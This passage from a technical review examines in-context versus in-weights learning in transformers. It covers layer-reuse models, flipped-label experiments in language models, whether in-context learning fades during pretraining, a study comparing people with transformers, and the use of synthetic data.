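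These runs show that the transience of in-context learning doesn't depend on images. They are weaker evidence about language, because only the vectors come from a language model. The small transformer's input is still eight labelled items and a query, with fixed arbitrary labels and no sentences. The data is also less varied than text, and more variety should make memorising take longer.

Kapl and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same architectural idea on Omniglot and on real text. On Omniglot, models that reuse layers kept more ICL than an ordinary model of the same depth. The researchers also trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words): an ordinary model with 3 billion weights and 36 layers, a model that grew to 36 layers by copying layers, and a looped model with 28 different layers, some of them repeated for a total of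 36 layer applications.

They measured how much the loss fell between about the 50th and the 500th token of a document:

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Both models that reuse layers scored higher than the ordinary model. They were worse at predicting the first few tokens, where there is little context to use, and then at least partly caught up. This resembles the Omniglot result, in which more in-context learning came with less in-weights learning.

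However, a model can get a higher ICL score simply because it starts with a higher loss. If one model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over a document and another's falls from 3.2 to 2.7, the second has the higher score but is worse throughout. This was true of the looped model, whose loss stayed above the ordinary model's even at the end. The grown model is better evidence, because its loss matched the ordinary model's at around the 1,000th token and was lower after that.

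The grown model also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its lead increased to about 7%, while the looped model's lead nearly disappeared. A lead that grows with the number of examples suggests better use of the context, but mathematics also depends on reasoning, which layer reuse may improve separately.

A further experiment links the results to induction heads. Switching off the heads that behaved most like induction heads hurt the grown and looped language models more than the ordinary one, both on few-shot tasks and in predicting later tokens. Kapl and colleagues also tested small models on RegBench, a stricter test than Omniglot of whether a model can infer a rule. Each RegBench sequence contains strings from an artificial language with its own grammar. The models that reuse layers predicted strings from new languages more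 accurately, although the looped model was twice as wide as the others.

Layer reuse therefore seems to favour use of the context in several quite different settings. However, the main language-model comparison at 3 billion weights has no ordinary shallow model, so it can't separate the effect of reusing layers from that of starting or staying shallow. The Omniglot comparison leaves the same question open, because an ordinary four-layer model did about as well as the grown one.

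### Flipped labels in language models

Wei and colleagues (2023) also gave language models a version of the flip probe in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped the labels of the examples in the prompt, so that positive film reviews, for example, were labelled negative and vice versa. They used six two-choice tasks, with 16 examples per class and 100 test questions per task, and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that fully followed the context would therefore score well below 50%.

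The largest models followed flipped labels. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. GPT-3 models of all sizes fell no lower than about 50%.

These figures convert roughly into the share of answers that follow the context. Suppose a model recognises the right class with probability $a$, its accuracy with normal labels, and then gives the flipped label in a share $w$ of cases. If its accuracy with flipped labels is $b$, then

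$$w = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

For text-davinci-002, $w$ is about 84%. As with the flip probe on Omniglot, a value near 50% is ambiguous.

Wei and colleagues also ran a test much like the ICL probe, replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, made models better at learning unfamiliar labels but less likely to override the usual meanings of familiar ones. It improved the smallest PaLM model's score with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6%. But with flipped labels, the tuned PaLM models never fell clearly below 50%, while the untuned ones fell as low as 31%. The ICL probe and the flip probe can likewise lead to different conclusions about the same Omniglot model.

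Newer tests also find that stored meanings are hard to override, but they are weaker evidence that small models can't do it at all. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that these models cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one, and these always differ.

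In the same study, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gave the flipped label on 52.6% of short film reviews after seeing eight flipped examples. The formula above gives a $w$ of about 53%, so the model could have been following the examples about half the time or guessing. Either way, the examples had a large effect, because the model labelled over 90% of reviews correctly without any examples.

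The design also made flipping harder than in the 2023 tests. The prompts had at most eight examples instead of 32, and six of the eight models were instruction-tuned. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative, which supports the normal meaning of the labels and so conflicted with the flipped examples. Omniglot tests give the model no context other than the examples.

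Other studies found more flipping:

- In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned flipped labels to some degree, including several with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. Models with attention gained the most from extra examples.
- In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model came to use flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.
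- *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as fitted in the prompt. They usually did significantly worse at learning flipped labels than normal ones.

The ability to follow flipped labels therefore looks more like a matter of degree than something that appears at a certain model size. It also depends on the number of examples, the instructions and the later training.

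Flipping labels also tests something slightly different in language than on Omniglot. On Omniglot, the label 23 means only the character it is paired with, whereas a word like "positive" already has a meaning that the model learned from other text. Gao and Gao found that when labels were meaningful words, the same kinds of heads carried the influence of the examples, while the influence of the words' meanings came from outside that circuit. This fits the idea of two competing sources. It also means that a language model has to overcome the label's existing meaning as well as any memorised pairing of a class with a label.

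### Does in-context learning fade in language models?

If transience carried over directly, language models would get worse at using examples as their training continued. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked at saved checkpoints of models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They gave each checkpoint 16 examples of a task, with three kinds of label:

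| Labels in the prompt | Ability measured |
|---|---|
| Correct | Both of the abilities below |
| Random choices from the usual labels | Recognising the task and using stored knowledge |
| Unrelated symbols | Learning the task from the examples |

With correct labels, performance was best at the end of training, so there was no general loss of ICL. But the scores for recognising tasks and for learning them often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, and they usually peaked at different times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities compete during training. The competition was weaker in larger models, much as wider transformers kept ICL longer on Omniglot.

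The evidence that in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning compete is only moderate. Two scores that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time, and only some of the models exceeded that rate. Opposite movements also don't show that one ability replaces the other. The test with unrelated symbols is the closest to the ICL probe, and a lasting decline in its score would be the clearest sign that ICL is transient.

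Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found an unusual ability that appears and then vanishes during training. They used checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of language models that learn to fill in missing words. In sentences of the form "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so that only position showed which was which. They then trained a simple classifier on ordinary sentences to read the part of speech from the model's internal vectors, and applied it to the random words.

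Accuracy on random words rose early in training and then fell to chance. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next word as GPT-3 does. With real words, the benefit of context declined much more slowly, though faster for common words than for rare ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective even though it was in the noun's place. The models came to rely on their weights sooner for common words than for rare ones, as Chan, Chen and colleagues also found with frequent and rare Omniglot characters.

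The fall to chance may overstate what the models lost. The classifier learned from real words, so it will come to rely on each word's own vector as training puts more information about the part of speech there. It could then fail on random words even if the model still recorded their positions. Random vectors also become less like those of real words as training continues.

A random word is also more novel than a held-out character, because the image encoder gives a new character a vector that reflects its shape, whereas a random word's vector means nothing. In a small model, Anand and colleagues preserved the ability by repeatedly resetting the word vectors during training so that the model couldn't depend on them. When they stopped resetting after a while, the model used its weights for common words and the context for rare and new ones. Penalising large weights preserved ICL on Omniglot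 but not this ability.

There is some evidence that particular uses of context fade in language models, but none here that ordinary few-shot learning does. This is consistent with the Omniglot results, where more classes or unequal class frequencies delayed the decline of in-context learning. Language has far more to memorise, so a model may finish training long before its in-context learning would begin to fade.

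### The same choice in people

People can also answer from memory or by using what is in front of them. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people a task modelled on the transformer experiments. Each person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with another picture in the centre. One picture in the ring was a copy of the central one, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told them this rule, but after each answer they learned whether they were right.

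Each picture kept its digit throughout training, so people could either discover the rule or memorise the answers. In the main experiment, groups of 30 people did 150 training trials with different Zipf exponents. The tests correspond to the ICL, IWL and flip probes: new pictures with a match (ICL), familiar pictures without a match (IWL), and familiar pictures whose match pointed to a different digit (flip).

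| Zipf exponent in training | People's score on new pictures | People's score from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. Small transformers showed the same pattern, and both people and transformers switched strategy at an exponent of about 1. When the rule gave a new digit for a familiar picture, people trained on varied pictures mostly followed the rule, while those trained on repeated pictures mostly gave the old answer.

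The agreement at the extremes is not very surprising, because almost any learner able to use both strategies would behave in much the same way there. At exponent 0, every central picture appeared only once in training, so there was almost nothing useful to memorise. At exponent 4, a single picture made up 139 of the 150 trials, and someone who remembered its digit could get 93% of the trials right.

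At the intermediate exponent of 1, hardly any person or transformer learned both strategies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield therefore doubt Chan and colleagues' suggestion that this exponent is especially favorable for having both abilities. An average over several models can look balanced even if each model has only one ability. Their networks were much smaller and had only ten labels, so this doesn't settle whether the same thing happened on Omniglot, but it is a good reason to report scores for individual runs.

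A different mixture worked better. Half the trials used equally common pictures and the other half had an exponent of 2. With this training, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both strategies.

People and transformers differed most clearly in how the order of training affected them. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later did better on new pictures than those trained in the reverse order, and they remembered familiar pictures just as well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. This forgetting followed a change in the training data, so it isn't quite the same as transience on Omniglot, where ICL fades even when the data stays the same.

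Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also compared how people and transformers find the answer. They blurred the screen except for a small window that people moved with the mouse. People trained on varied pictures usually looked for the matching picture and then moved to the digit three steps away, so they linked only the pair they needed. The transformer first linked every picture to its digit and then searched for the match, as an induction circuit does.

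Other differences also weaken the comparison. People were told in the instructions that there was a rule and that finding it would give them a perfect score, and they had a lifetime of experience looking for rules. The transformers started from random weights and trained on 640,000 sequences, over 4,000 times as many as a person saw. "In-weights" and "in-context" describe how people behaved in the tests, and that behavior doesn't show that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge differently.

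### Fully synthetic data

The transformers in the human study received a list of eight random numbers in place of each image, a design based on a 2023 study by Gautam Reddy. Such data is common in theoretical work because the experimenter controls everything about it.

In the usual version, each class has a random centre $\mu$, and each exemplar is

$$x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma$ sets the variation within a class. If every coordinate of $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ has a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two exemplars of different classes is

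$$1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

times that between two exemplars of the same class. The ratio is 5 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 2 at $\sigma = 1$, and at $\sigma = 0$ every match is an exact copy. On Omniglot, experimenters can vary the number of drawings but have no such dial for how much they differ.

Synthetic data also avoids several problems with the Omniglot splits. The supply of classes is unlimited, a held-out class is never a rotated version of a training class, and no symmetric character has several labels. The models are small enough to train many times. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained 30 for each distribution, which let them see that individual models differed from the average. In 2023, Singh and colleagues did two runs per setting.

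The simplicity also makes proofs possible. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* treats tokens as interchangeable apart from their fixed associations, so swapping tokens while preserving those associations leaves the task unchanged. It proves that a network which starts in a certain small set of weight settings stays there throughout training, so a few numbers can describe its progress. Networks that started elsewhere moved towards this set in experiments, but the proof does not cover them.

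A real E looks more like an F than like an O, and two people's versions of a letter differ in slant and proportion, not by independent noise in every pixel. An encoder has to learn which differences matter, and what it learns affects both matching and memorising. Experiments with random vectors don't require this learning, so they leave out one likely reason why in-context learning is so much harder to produce on photographs.

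Synthetic data and images would complement each other. An experimenter could fix the number of synthetic classes at 80, as on CIFAR-100, and raise $\sigma$ from zero until in-context learning stopped appearing, then repeat this with 1,600 classes. This would measure how in-context learning depends on the difficulty of matching and the number of classes together, two factors that researchers have not been able to separate in experiments on photographs. Tests on Omniglot and CIFAR-100 could then show whether the same limits hold when a network has to learn what makes two images alike.
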